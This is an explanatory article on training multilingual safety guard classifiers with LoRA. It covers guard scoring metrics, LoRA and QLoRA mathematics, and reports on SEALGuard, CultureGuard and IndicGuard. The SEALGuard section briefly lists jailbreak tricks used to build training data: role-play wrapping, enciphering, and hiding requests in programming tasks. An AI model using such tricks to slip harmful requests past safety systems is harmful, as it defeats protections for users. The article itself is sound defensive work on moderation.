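# LoRA fine-tuning of multilingual language models into safety classifiers

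## Guard models, multilingual backbones and the scores used to judge them

A guard model is a classifier that labels a user's message to an AI chat system, or the system's reply, as safe or unsafe. Developers use guards because a chat model's own training does not prevent every harmful answer, and because they can replace or tighten a separate classifier without retraining the chat model. Most guards were first built for English. To make one for Thai or Hindi, developers often take a large language model that already handles many languages, freeze its weights, and train a small set of added weights on labelled safety examples. They usually do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains two thin matrices beside each large weight matrix it adjusts.

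Whether LoRA fine-tuning works depends on how well it turns a general multilingual model into a safety classifier, how much of the model's general ability it preserves (including in other languages), and how much local data it needs. Local data means safety examples that reflect the norms, topics and wording of a particular region.

### What a guard reads and where it sits

Many later guards follow the pattern set by Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023), a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model fine-tuned on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled items. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions of what each forbids, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The output starts with "safe" or "unsafe". A language model assigns a probability to every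 possible next word, so the probability of "unsafe" in that first position serves as a score between 0 and 1. The content is classed as unsafe if the score exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. Other guards get their score from a classification head, a small output layer used instead of a generated word.

Judging prompts and judging responses are different tasks. In Inan and colleagues' example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives a harmful answer by suggesting stealing one from a zoo. The reverse happens when an assistant refuses a dangerous request.

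Responses seem harder to classify than prompts. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and used it to evaluate Llama-Guard-3-8B, a later Meta guard with 8 billion parameters. When a harmless prompt had drawn a harmful response, the guard got the pair wrong more than 99 percent of the time, often passing both as safe. The guard also relied partly on the prompt to judge the response. When the researchers hid the prompts, it passed 26 percent of harmful responses to harmful prompts as safe, up from 16 percent.

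A guard model can check prompts before they reach the chat model and block them or attach a warning, or it can check the chat model's answers and withhold or rewrite them. Blocking is the usual choice, but it is blunt. Tasawong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, a chat model, with and without Llama-Guard-3-8B checking its prompts. Blocking flagged prompts raised the share of safe responses from 85.4 to 95.0 percent, but it lowered the share of prompts that got a real answer from 81.5 to 61.6 percent. Some of that drop is desirable, since harmful requests should be refused. Passing flagged prompts to the chat model with a warning gave 91.4 percent safe responses and 69.0 percent of prompts answered.

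### Multilingual backbones

The backbone is the pretrained model that a builder adapts into a guard. A multilingual backbone has learned from text in many languages, though in very unequal shares. Developers seldom publish these shares, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them by having each open model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and measuring how much of the output was in each language. For Llama 2, whose real shares are public, the estimates matched the true ordering fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes). The models they examined leaned much more towards English than the web does. About 40 percent of documents in CommonCrawl, a huge public crawl of the web, are in English, compared with about 90 percent of Llama 2's training text.

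The imbalance appears even in arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B solved 78.8 percent of a set of school maths problems in English but only 53.2 percent of the same problems in Telugu. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 95.6 percent of them in English and 74.4 percent in Swahili.

Takase and Honda found that maths and general-knowledge scores in Japanese rose with the total computation spent on training, whatever the language, while scores on Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text. The fits are loose because the models came from different developers, but individual comparisons support them. Sarashina2.2-3B, which was trained heavily on Japanese text, scored 52.0 on one set of questions about Japan, compared with 35.4 for Qwen2.5-32B, a model ten times larger. On maths in Japanese, Sarashina scored 60.4 and Qwen 82.4. A stronger backbone may therefore improve a guard model's reasoning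 in Thai without adding much knowledge of what offends people in Thailand.

A multilingual model's weakness in languages other than English comes from too little training text in those languages, not from the English text itself. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a 1.1-billion-parameter model's error on other languages stayed fairly steady until English took up around 40 percent of a fixed training budget. Adding more English did no harm when there was enough text in the other languages.

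Safety training adds another imbalance between languages. All of the first Llama Guard's safety examples were in English, and Inan and colleagues warned that they could not vouch for it in other languages. Such a guard has learned which English requests to label "unsafe", which helps it classify a request in Lao only to the extent that the backbone represents the Lao request and its English equivalent similarly. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies, covering both chat models and guards, and concluded that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably. The causes they list include uneven pretraining and a shortage of examples in the native language.

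In *SEALGuard*, which introduces a LoRA-trained guard for Southeast Asia, Shan and Yang (2025) tested Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B on unsafe English prompts and on machine translations of them into nine languages of the region. Its recall, the share of unsafe prompts it flagged, fell from 58.8 percent in English to 49.6 percent in translation. Thai is the only one of the nine among the eight languages Meta supports, according to Microsoft Azure's copy of the model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

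The nine-point fall is real, but language cannot fully explain why the guard missed unsafe prompts, because it already missed 41 of every 100 in English. On Shan and Yang's full test, which adds harmless prompts and deliberate attacks, more than 90 percent of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, but it did not flag many.

### Language, policy and culture

A guard model has to interpret the language correctly, apply the right safety policy and take some account of the culture. It can fail at any one of these while succeeding at the other two.

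To isolate the effect of language, Tasawong and colleagues took 600 prompts from existing English safety tests and had fluent speakers correct the translations. PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B, a small multilingual guard, scored 91.3 AUPRC in English and 56.7 in Burmese. AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks unsafe items above safe ones, with 100 as perfect. The set has roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, so the Burmese score is close to what a random ordering would get.

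A safety policy states which categories count as unsafe and where the line falls within each. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) provides an example of a policy mismatch, because its guard sorts items into safe, controversial and unsafe and lets the user decide how to treat the controversial ones. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter version's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on two English test sets.

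| How the user counts "controversial" | F1 on Aegis | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| as unsafe | 91.4 | 68.9 |
| as safe | 76.0 | 82.8 |

Only the decision threshold changes, while the model and the language stay the same. The threshold that works better on one test set works worse on the other.

Policies also vary with the law. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions and treated French and Canadian French as separate settings with different rules. A builder can write the policy into the guard's input, as Inan and colleagues did. With another organisation's categories and a few examples in the prompt, Llama Guard's AUPRC on that organisation's test set rose from 83.7 to 87.2. However, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image guards, found that models could often recognise a risky picture but did not reliably revise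 their verdict when a different policy applied.

A guard model can misjudge a prompt in English, its best language, when the harm depends on a local norm. In Tasawong and colleagues' test, Llama-Guard-3-8B reached an AUPRC of 93.9 on general English prompts but 56.7 on English prompts asking for content that breaks Southeast Asian taboos. It passed a request for ways to violate the traditions of alms-giving in Myanmar, which annotators labelled unsafe. It also flagged a proposed newsletter telling people they may touch Buddhist monks without asking, which the annotators considered acceptable. The guard scored 97.3 on English prompts that mention regional festivals, landmarks or public figures but have a plain intent, so local names did not cause the drop.

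The drop to 56.7 probably overstates the problem, because AUPRC tends to fall when a smaller share of the test items are unsafe. The taboo set contains many "sensitive" prompts, which annotators disagreed about and the researchers counted as safe. The share of unsafe items does not affect the two errors about Myanmar.

Most real tests mix these failures. In the Qwen Team's results, Llama-Guard-3-8B has an F1 of 70.3 on general safety prompts translated into Chinese and 19.8 on Chinese prompts about politics. The model's policy may leave such prompts out, or it may not know the events and people involved, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

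### The scores

Each verdict lands in one of four cells. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe item that the guard flags and a false negative (FN) an unsafe item that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe item that it flags and a true negative (TN) a safe item that it passes. Five common scores follow from the counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe.
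- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. Shan and Yang call it defense success rate.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low. Computed for the unsafe class, it goes by the name harmful-F1.
- Over-refusal = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the guard flags. Testers often measure it on items that merely look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.
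- Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe items passed. A coin flip earns 0.5 however many of the items are unsafe.

All five depend on the threshold. Two other scores, ROC-AUC and AUPRC, summarize performance across all possible thresholds. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one, so 0.5 means no ability to tell them apart. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A random ordering gives an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe items in the test set, so AUPRC figures are hard to compare between test sets where that share differs.

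An invented example shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. Suppose a guard scores 500 prompts, 100 of them unsafe. It scores 40 unsafe and 4 safe prompts at 0.5 or more, 50 unsafe and 16 safe prompts between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 10 unsafe and 380 safe prompts below 0.1.

| Threshold | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Over-refusal | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
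| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 4 | 396 | 90.9% | 40% | 55.6% | 1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 380 | 81.8% | 90% | 85.7% | 5% | 92.5% |

The guard ranks prompts well. If the order within each band is random, its ROC-AUC is about 0.93 and its AUPRC is about 0.83, compared with a chance AUPRC of 0.20. Yet at the usual threshold it misses 60 of 100 unsafe prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 catches 50 of those 60 without retraining, but adds 16 false alarms.

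Tasawong and colleagues found that F1 for Llama-Guard-3-8B and for ShieldGemma 9B, a Google guard, peaked at a threshold of about 0.1. The smaller ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC of 83.1 on their general English prompts but an F1 of only 44.8, with 5.2 percent of safe prompts flagged, which implies a recall of roughly 30 percent. In Burmese its AUPRC fell to 74.0 and its F1 to 8.2. A good part of that F1 loss came from scores falling below a fixed threshold, so F1 alone understates how well the guard can distinguish harmful Burmese prompts from safe ones. Finding a better threshold still takes some labelled Burmese examples, though probably far fewer than training does.

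Changing a guard model's threshold cannot fix a poor ranking of harmful and harmless text. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in eleven languages on hateful statements that contain no slurs and harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. In Hindi written in Latin letters, the guard flagged 19.9 percent of the harmless sentences, its lowest over-refusal rate in any of the languages. But it also missed 77.1 percent of the hateful statements, against 8.6 percent in English. Its ROC-AUC in Hindi was 0.54, barely better than guessing, so the low false-alarm rate came from a guard that could hardly tell the two kinds of sentence apart and flagged little of either. The three researchers disclose ties to a company that develops harm-detection systems. They also used the guard outside its intended job of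 judging requests to a chat model, so the exact rates may not carry over to that setting.

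## The mathematics of low-rank adaptation in a guard model

To improve a guard's ranking, a builder must change how the model computes its score. Full fine-tuning does this by adjusting every weight, while LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) trains far fewer values.

### The update and its rank

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns turns an input vector x of k numbers into an output of d numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a second path:

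h = Wx + sBAx

A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training updates only A and B. The rank r is usually far smaller than d or k, so A compresses the input to r numbers and B expands those to d numbers.

The product BA is also a sum of r terms, b₁a₁ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ, where aᵢ is the i-th row of A and bᵢ is the i-th column of B. Each term takes the dot product of aᵢ with the input, which measures how far the input points in that direction, and adds bᵢ, scaled by that dot product, to the output. A rank-1 update therefore responds to one direction in the input and changes the output along one direction, and a rank-8 update uses eight of each.

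Shan and Yang used rank 8 for SEALGuard, whose backbone, SeaLLMs-v3-7B, works with vectors of 3,584 numbers. A square matrix of that size has 3,584 × 3,584 = 12,845,056 weights. The LoRA matrices A and B have 8 × 3,584 entries each, or 57,344 together, about 0.45 percent as many. For a d × k matrix, LoRA of rank r trains r(d + k) values instead of dk, so doubling the rank doubles the number of trained values.

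Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, and the guard begins as an exact copy of its backbone. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h, meaning how much the training error changes as each output number changes. For one input, the gradients of the two matrices are:

- for B: s g(Ax)ᵀ
- for A: s Bᵀg xᵀ

Because B starts at zero, A has no gradient at the first step and only B changes. If both started at zero, neither would ever change. Changes in A begin to affect the output as B grows. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this as an effective learning rate that rises during training.

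### Alpha and the two scalings

Hu and colleagues use s = α/r, where α is a constant the builder chooses. They set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it, because with Adam, the usual training algorithm, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate.

Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argued for s = α/√r instead. The first training step gives the idea. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a step on input x sets B to −ηs g(Ax)ᵀ. The adapter then changes the output for any other input x′ by

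−ηs² (Ax · Ax′) g

The dot product in brackets adds up r terms of the same average size, so the whole change grows as s²r. With s = α/r, this is α²/r, which shrinks as the rank rises, while with s = α/√r it stays at α². Kalajdzievski proved a general version of this result for very large ranks and then fine-tuned Llama 2 at ranks from 4 to 2,048. With α/r, the gradients shrank at high rank and every rank ended with a similar loss, whereas with α/√r the higher ranks reached a lower loss.

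Thinking Machines kept the α/r scaling and still matched full fine-tuning with high-rank LoRA. The best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. The training algorithm probably explains much of the disagreement. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the size of B's first step does not depend on s. The change in output then grows as sr, and setting s = α/r keeps it constant. Thinking Machines also tuned the learning rate for each rank, while Kalajdzievski's main comparison used a single rate. Kalajdzievski did check that rank 4 could not match the high ranks at any learning rate. This is good evidence that the extra capacity helped, but not that high ranks need the new scaling.

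In a guard model, α means little on its own. The multiplier s is 4 in SEALGuard (α = 32, rank 8) and 2 in the guard that Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe in *IndicGuard* (α = 32, rank 16), assuming the usual α/r. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) used α = 64 and rank 16 with the square-root rule, which gives s = 16, whereas α/r would give 4. Learning rates don't carry over safely between such set-ups, and the learning rate mattered a good deal in the *Task Format* experiment.

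### Which matrices receive adapters

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and usually holds more of the weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention, and mostly just two of its four matrices, called query and value. The choice of matrices affected accuracy even when the number of trained parameters was fixed at 18 million. GPT-3 scored 71.4 percent at turning questions into database queries with adapters on the query and key matrices, and 73.7 percent with adapters on query and value.

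Later work favours placing adapters on more of the model's linear layers. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) matched full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with adapters on every linear layer, but not with query and value adapters alone. Thinking Machines found that, on Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 (0.25 billion trained values) did worse than feed-forward-only adapters at rank 128 (0.24 billion).

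None of these comparisons involved safety classification, but guard builders have mostly followed them. Alderete et al. and Bramhecha et al. adapted both the attention and feed-forward parts. Shan and Yang also adapted the embedding table, which assigns each of the model's 152,064 tokens its starting vector. The table has about 545 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 1,245,184. The adapter can change how the model represents a Thai or Lao token before the first layer.

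### Memory and the 4-bit backbone

Training with Adam normally requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each trained weight. For the 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, that adds 38.5 million numbers under full fine-tuning and 172,032 under rank-8 LoRA. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4 on the query and value matrices, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

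LoRA saves less computation than memory. Full fine-tuning performs three large multiplications per matrix: one to compute the output, one to pass the gradient back to the input, and one to compute the gradient of W. LoRA skips only the third, because the gradient must still pass back through the frozen matrices to reach adapters in earlier layers. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. Its formula gives 67 percent for the 3,584 by 3,584 matrix at rank 8.

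The frozen backbone is then the main thing left in memory. QLoRA, the method of Dettmers and colleagues, shrinks it by storing each weight in 4 bits. The procedure splits the weights into blocks of 64, divides each block by its largest absolute value, and rounds every result to one of 16 levels. Pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so the levels sit closer together near zero, where most weights lie. This set of levels is called 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4. During training, the software converts the stored values back to 16 bits for each multiplication:

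h = Ŵx + sBAx

Here Ŵ is the rounded version of W. Gradients pass through Ŵ but update only A and B, which stay in 16 bits.

For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the 4-bit backbone took 5,048 megabytes of memory and the LoRA weights took 26, so lowering the rank saves almost no memory. Bramhecha and colleagues also used LoRA with a 4-bit backbone to train their guard for ten Indian languages and English. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on two graphics cards with 14.5 gigabytes of memory each.

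Dettmers and colleagues found that 4-bit training matched 16-bit fine-tuning on their benchmarks. Those benchmarks were mainly in English, so the results don't show whether rounding reduces performance more in a language the backbone handles less well.

### How the adapted model gives a verdict

After the last layer, the model has a vector f that summarises the input. A guard can turn f into a verdict in three ways, and Alderete and colleagues trained the same small model with all three.

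| Format | What turns f into a verdict | Training loss for one example | Positions that count towards the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head | a new layer with two outputs | −log p(correct class) | 1 |
| Generated word | the model's existing output layer | −Σ log p(yₜ given x and earlier y) | 2: the word and an end marker |
| Word and reason | the model's existing output layer | the same sum over a longer answer | 37 on average |

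In each case the loss is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. For an unsafe prompt, the loss on the word "unsafe" is 1.61 if the model gives that word a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

A classification head starts from random values, so developers train it in full even when they train only LoRA adapters in the rest of the model. This makes adaptation fairly easy, because the adapters only need to make safe and unsafe items separable in f, and the head can learn the boundary between them.

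A generated verdict adds no new layer. The output layer has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a row with f gives that token's score. The log-odds between the two verdict words are therefore

log [p(unsafe) / p(safe)] = (u_unsafe − u_safe) · f

where each u is the row for that word. Alderete and colleagues kept this layer frozen under LoRA, so the adapters had to move f along a direction that pretraining had already fixed. They also had to raise the verdict words above roughly 50,000 other tokens. This looks harder than training a head, though in their experiment the two formats scored about the same.

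In the sum for a generated answer, x is the whole prompt, including the safety policy and the message to be judged, and y is only the answer. Shan and Yang masked the prompt tokens, so the model processes them but they add no terms to the loss. Without masking, the loss could have hundreds of terms training the model to reproduce policy text and harmful requests, and only one or two training it to give the verdict. With masking, the verdict's gradient still flows back through the adapters at the prompt positions, so they can learn to process the request differently.

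A reason that follows the verdict can't change it at test time, because the model has already generated the verdict. The reason can help only by shaping the weights during training. Bramhecha and colleagues used a longer structured answer with up to three fields: whether the prompt is safe, whether the response is safe, and which harm categories apply. The response verdict comes second, so it can depend on the prompt verdict. They counted an answer as an error if their software could not parse it.

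### Whether freezing protects other languages

Shan and Yang argue that LoRA preserves SeaLLM's multilingual abilities because the original weights stay frozen. Freezing does preserve those abilities in the stored backbone, but it doesn't guarantee that the guard keeps them when it runs with the adapter active.

Switching an adapter off restores the backbone exactly. A builder can also merge the adapter by storing W + sBA as a single matrix, which avoids the adapter's extra computation. Subtracting sBA later recovers W, apart from small rounding errors. After 4-bit training, removing the adapter restores the rounded Ŵ rather than the original W. Merging the adapter into the original W therefore produces a slightly different model from the one that was trained.

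Removable adapters are useful in practice because one server can hold a single backbone and several adapters. A design called LoRA-Guard, for example, uses the same backbone for chat and for moderation. But a builder who keeps a copy of the original model can also undo full fine-tuning, and the ability to undo a change is little evidence of what the changed model can do.

While the adapter is active or merged, every input goes through the same formula, Wx + sBAx, regardless of its language. For example, suppose each input x is a pair of numbers, W leaves it unchanged, and training on English has produced a rank-1 adapter with A = (1, 0) and sB = (0, 2)ᵀ. The adapter adds twice the first number to the second. Suppose also that later layers classify the input as "unsafe" when the second number exceeds 1.5.

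| Input | x | Overlap Ax | Output without adapter | Output with adapter | Verdict with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful English request | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | unsafe, correct |
| The same request in Thai | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 2.0) | unsafe, correct |
| Harmless Thai question | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 2.2) | unsafe, wrong |
| Harmful request in Thai slang | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | safe, wrong |

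Without the adapter, the model passes all four inputs as safe. The adapter corrects the Thai translation, even though the training data had no Thai examples, because that input has an overlap of 0.6 with A and so gets 60 percent of the English shift. This effect is called transfer. The same multiplication also causes interference, where the harmless question is wrongly flagged because it has a larger overlap and gets a larger shift. The slang request has no overlap, so it gets no shift from the English training and still passes as safe.

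By the gradient formulas, each training input x changes the rows of A by multiples of xᵀ, so A comes to point towards the training inputs. After plain gradient descent on English alone, A is its random starting value plus a combination of English inputs. A Thai vector that resembles those inputs is shifted in a similar way. A Thai vector unrelated to all of them is still multiplied by the random part of A, which the example leaves out, so it will generally shift too, but only a little.

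To protect knowledge worth keeping, *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) proposes choosing A so that AX ≈ 0, where X holds sample inputs representing that knowledge, and then training only B. BAX then stays close to zero whatever B becomes. In a multilingual guard, if X included all kinds of Thai text, Thai would be safe from interference, but the guard could hardly learn anything about harmful Thai requests through that matrix. The method makes most sense if the directions that signal harm differ from those that carry the rest of the language.

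Real guards have many layers, and each passes its altered output to the next, so later layers can enlarge or cancel a shift. They also place the user's message inside a fixed prompt. SEALGuard's instructions and category descriptions are in English whatever language the user writes in, and the model reads them all before giving its verdict. This shared text probably makes English and Thai inputs look more alike when the model forms its verdict. That may help moderation transfer between languages, but it also makes a guard's verdicts a poor measure of how well the same model would answer an ordinary question in Thai.

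### How much overlap and how much rank

Theory does not give the size of the overlap between languages in a particular backbone, and even a measured overlap might not predict the damage. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) compared forgetting with the angle between the directions in which two tasks' gradients push the weights. On artificial tasks, forgetting rose as the tasks became more separate, with a correlation of 0.994, although one might expect tasks at right angles not to interfere with each other. On image classification, the simple correlation was negative, at −0.51, and turned positive only in a layer-by-layer analysis. These were small experiments on tasks, not languages, and the change of sign is a good reason to measure a guard's abilities directly instead of inferring them from geometry.

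It is also unclear what rank is adequate. When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3 on a database-query task with adapters on the attention query and value matrices, it scored 73.4 percent at rank 1 and 73.5 percent at rank 64. Kalajdzievski objected that the α/r scaling may have hidden the benefit of higher ranks and proposed a different scaling, but the theorem behind it is about stable training and does not identify the best rank.

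Counting bits suggests that learning a guard's labels takes little capacity. A safe-or-unsafe label carries at most one bit, so the labels on SEALGuard's 14,800 training examples carry at most 14,800 bits, while the rank-8 adapter on one square matrix already has 57,344 trained values. Written reasons add information, but the total is still modest. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text contains about one bit per token. At that rate, the 29,095 examples that Alderete and colleagues used, with 37 counted tokens each, contain about 1.1 million bits, while their adapters have 8.1 million values.

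This count covers storing the answers, not teaching the model a language it barely knows. Hu and colleagues doubted that a small rank would be enough when the task is in a different language from the pretraining text. In the one GPT-3 layer they examined closely, a rank-4 update mainly amplified, by a factor of about 21, directions that were present but not prominent in the frozen weights. If guards work the same way, LoRA should do best where the backbone already partly separates harmful from harmless requests. A backbone trained on little Burmese text may have few such directions to amplify, and raising the rank would not supply the missing examples.

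## Reports from builders: three multilingual guards trained with LoRA

The builders of SEALGuard, CultureGuard and IndicGuard made their guards in much the same way, by training LoRA adapters on a multilingual chat model, but they report very different improvements. SEALGuard's F1 was 72 points higher than its untrained backbone's, while CultureGuard's gain was about 8 points. Most of that difference comes from how well each backbone did before training and from what each test measured, and little of it seems to come from the training methods.

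### SEALGuard

Shan, Yang and colleagues built SEALGuard on SeaLLMs-v3-7B-Chat, a model for Southeast Asia. The model's family covers twelve languages, according to *SeaLLMs 3*, the paper that introduced it. These include all ten that SEALGuard handles: English, Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Malay, Tagalog, Burmese, Khmer and Lao.

Shan and colleagues collected 29,604 English prompts. The 18,846 safe ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions for training chat models. Another 8,959 were unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful subjects. The remaining 1,799 were jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a safety system. The researchers made these by taking unsafe requests from four other test sets and applying nine known tricks, such as wrapping the request in a role-play script, enciphering it or hiding it in a programming task. They then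 used Google Translate to expand the set to 296,040 prompts in ten languages.

Only 5 percent of the prompts were used for training, with another 5 percent for validation and 90 percent for testing. All ten versions of a prompt stayed in the same part, so the guard was never tested on a prompt it had trained on in another language. The 14,800 training items therefore contain only about 1,480 different English prompts. Training ran on two RTX 3090s, which are consumer graphics cards.

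Shan and colleagues compared the trained guard with the same backbone given only the safety instructions. They also tried NeMo, an NVIDIA toolkit that turns a model into a guard without changing its weights, and repeated everything with a 1.5-billion-parameter SeaLLM.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, instructions only | 15.1 | 89.5 | 25.8 |
| 7B with NeMo | 49.9 | 77.2 | 60.6 |
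| 7B with LoRA (SEALGuard) | 97.2 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| 1.5B, instructions only | 18.5 | 60.1 | 28.3 |
| 1.5B with NeMo | 89.5 | 34.9 | 50.2 |
| 1.5B with LoRA | 96.5 | 98.2 | 97.3 |

About 36 percent of the test prompts are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 53, twice the untrained backbone's score. The small model with NeMo came close to flagging everything. Its precision implies that it flagged about 96 percent of the safe prompts.

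By the same arithmetic, nearly all of SEALGuard's gain came from catching unsafe prompts that the untrained 7B model had let through. Training raised the share of unsafe prompts flagged from 15 percent to 97 percent, while the share of safe prompts flagged hardly changed, falling from about 1 percent to about 0.6 percent.

### CultureGuard

NVIDIA's guard began with an English safety dataset that already had labels. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, wanted examples that suited other cultures as well as other languages, and they produced them without human annotators:

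1. A 70-billion-parameter language model separated prompts tied to a particular culture from general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house.
2. A second model rewrote the cultural prompts for each target culture, still in English. For India, it might turn a request for jokes about Jews into one for jokes about Sardars, a common target of jokes there.
3. Four models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The team kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label.
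4. Google Translate put the prompts into Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese.
5. The team translated each result back into English and dropped it if an English guard now gave a different verdict. Another model scored the quality of the translations, and the worst ones went too.

They added about 10,000 synthetic English jailbreaks and their translations. The full dataset has 386,661 items in nine languages. Taking out the two test sets leaves about 360,000 for training and validation, or 24 times as many as SEALGuard had for training.

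The backbone was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the team's own test, the fine-tuned guard had a harmful-F1 of 85.2 on prompts and 85.5 on responses. Without fine-tuning, the backbone scored 77.6 and 78.5 when given the same safety instructions. Llama 3.1 405B, about fifty times larger, scored 84.6 and 83.6 without fine-tuning. With LoRA training, the small model performed about as well as the much larger one, at least on this safety policy.

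Safety training doesn't always help, however. An earlier NVIDIA guard used the same 8-billion-parameter backbone but English safety data. It scored 86.3 on English prompts but only 50.0 on Japanese ones. Its average across the nine languages was 63.9, compared with 77.6 for the untrained backbone. Most of the drop probably came from the lack of other languages in training, since a version of CultureGuard trained on plain translations averaged 84.8.

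### IndicGuard

Bramhecha and colleagues took general and jailbreak prompts in English and culturally adapted prompts in Hindi from CultureGuard's dataset, then used Google Translate to extend them to ten Indian languages. Each language has 25,007 training items and 1,964 test items. If English has the same number, the training set has about 275,000 items.

They trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for one pass through this data. Its mean F1 was 0.880 on prompts and 0.885 on responses. Prompt F1 ranged from 0.872 in Tamil to 0.891 in English. These figures average the F1 for the safe and unsafe classes, weighted by the number of items in each, so they aren't directly comparable with CultureGuard's harmful-F1.

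Bramhecha and colleagues did not report how Gemma performed before training, so their results do not show how much LoRA helped. They instead compared IndicGuard with CultureGuard on prompts from all eleven languages together, where IndicGuard scored 0.881 and CultureGuard 0.819. The comparison favored IndicGuard because the test came from its own data and CultureGuard had trained on only two of the languages, English and Hindi. IndicGuard led by 3 points in English and nearly 6 in Hindi.

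The comparison on responses has another problem, an apparent copying error that probably makes IndicGuard's 6-point lead too large. CultureGuard's score with jailbreaks included matches its score without them to four decimal places in all eleven languages. It did better on jailbreaks than on the other items, so including them should have raised the score.

### The recipes compared

| | SEALGuard | CultureGuard | IndicGuard |
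|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | SeaLLMs-v3-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-IT, in 4 bits |
| Rank | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Alpha | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001, with warm-up and decay | 0.00001, constant | 0.00002, with warm-up and decay |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | not reported | 5 | 1 |
| Training examples | 14,800 | about 360,000, including validation | about 275,000 |
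| Languages | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Hardware | 2 RTX 3090 | 8 A100 | 2 T4 |

The ranks are low and alpha is the same in all three. Shan and colleagues say they followed settings common in LoRA fine-tuning, and the settings for the other two guards look equally conventional. The learning rates differ by a factor of ten and the amount of data by much more, yet all three guards worked. LoRA therefore doesn't seem very sensitive to these choices for this task, although we can't tell from these reports which settings are best.

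The most useful practical result is that a university group or a small company could afford to train a guard for its own languages. CultureGuard needed eight A100s, which are expensive data-centre processors, but the other two teams each used two much cheaper cards.

For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on three language models with 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages combine machine translations with real conversations between people and chatbots. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra-7b-instruct-guard*, for Catalan, Spanish and English, has LoRA adapters only in its attention layers. Its 21,335 training examples include 5,016 that people annotated.

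### Why the gains differ so much

| Guard and test | Score used | Untrained backbone | With LoRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEALGuard, prompts | F1 | 25.8 | 98.1 | 72 |
| Salamandra guard | weighted F1 | 66.1 | 79.7 | 14 |
| CultureGuard, prompts | harmful-F1 | 77.6 | 85.2 | 8 |
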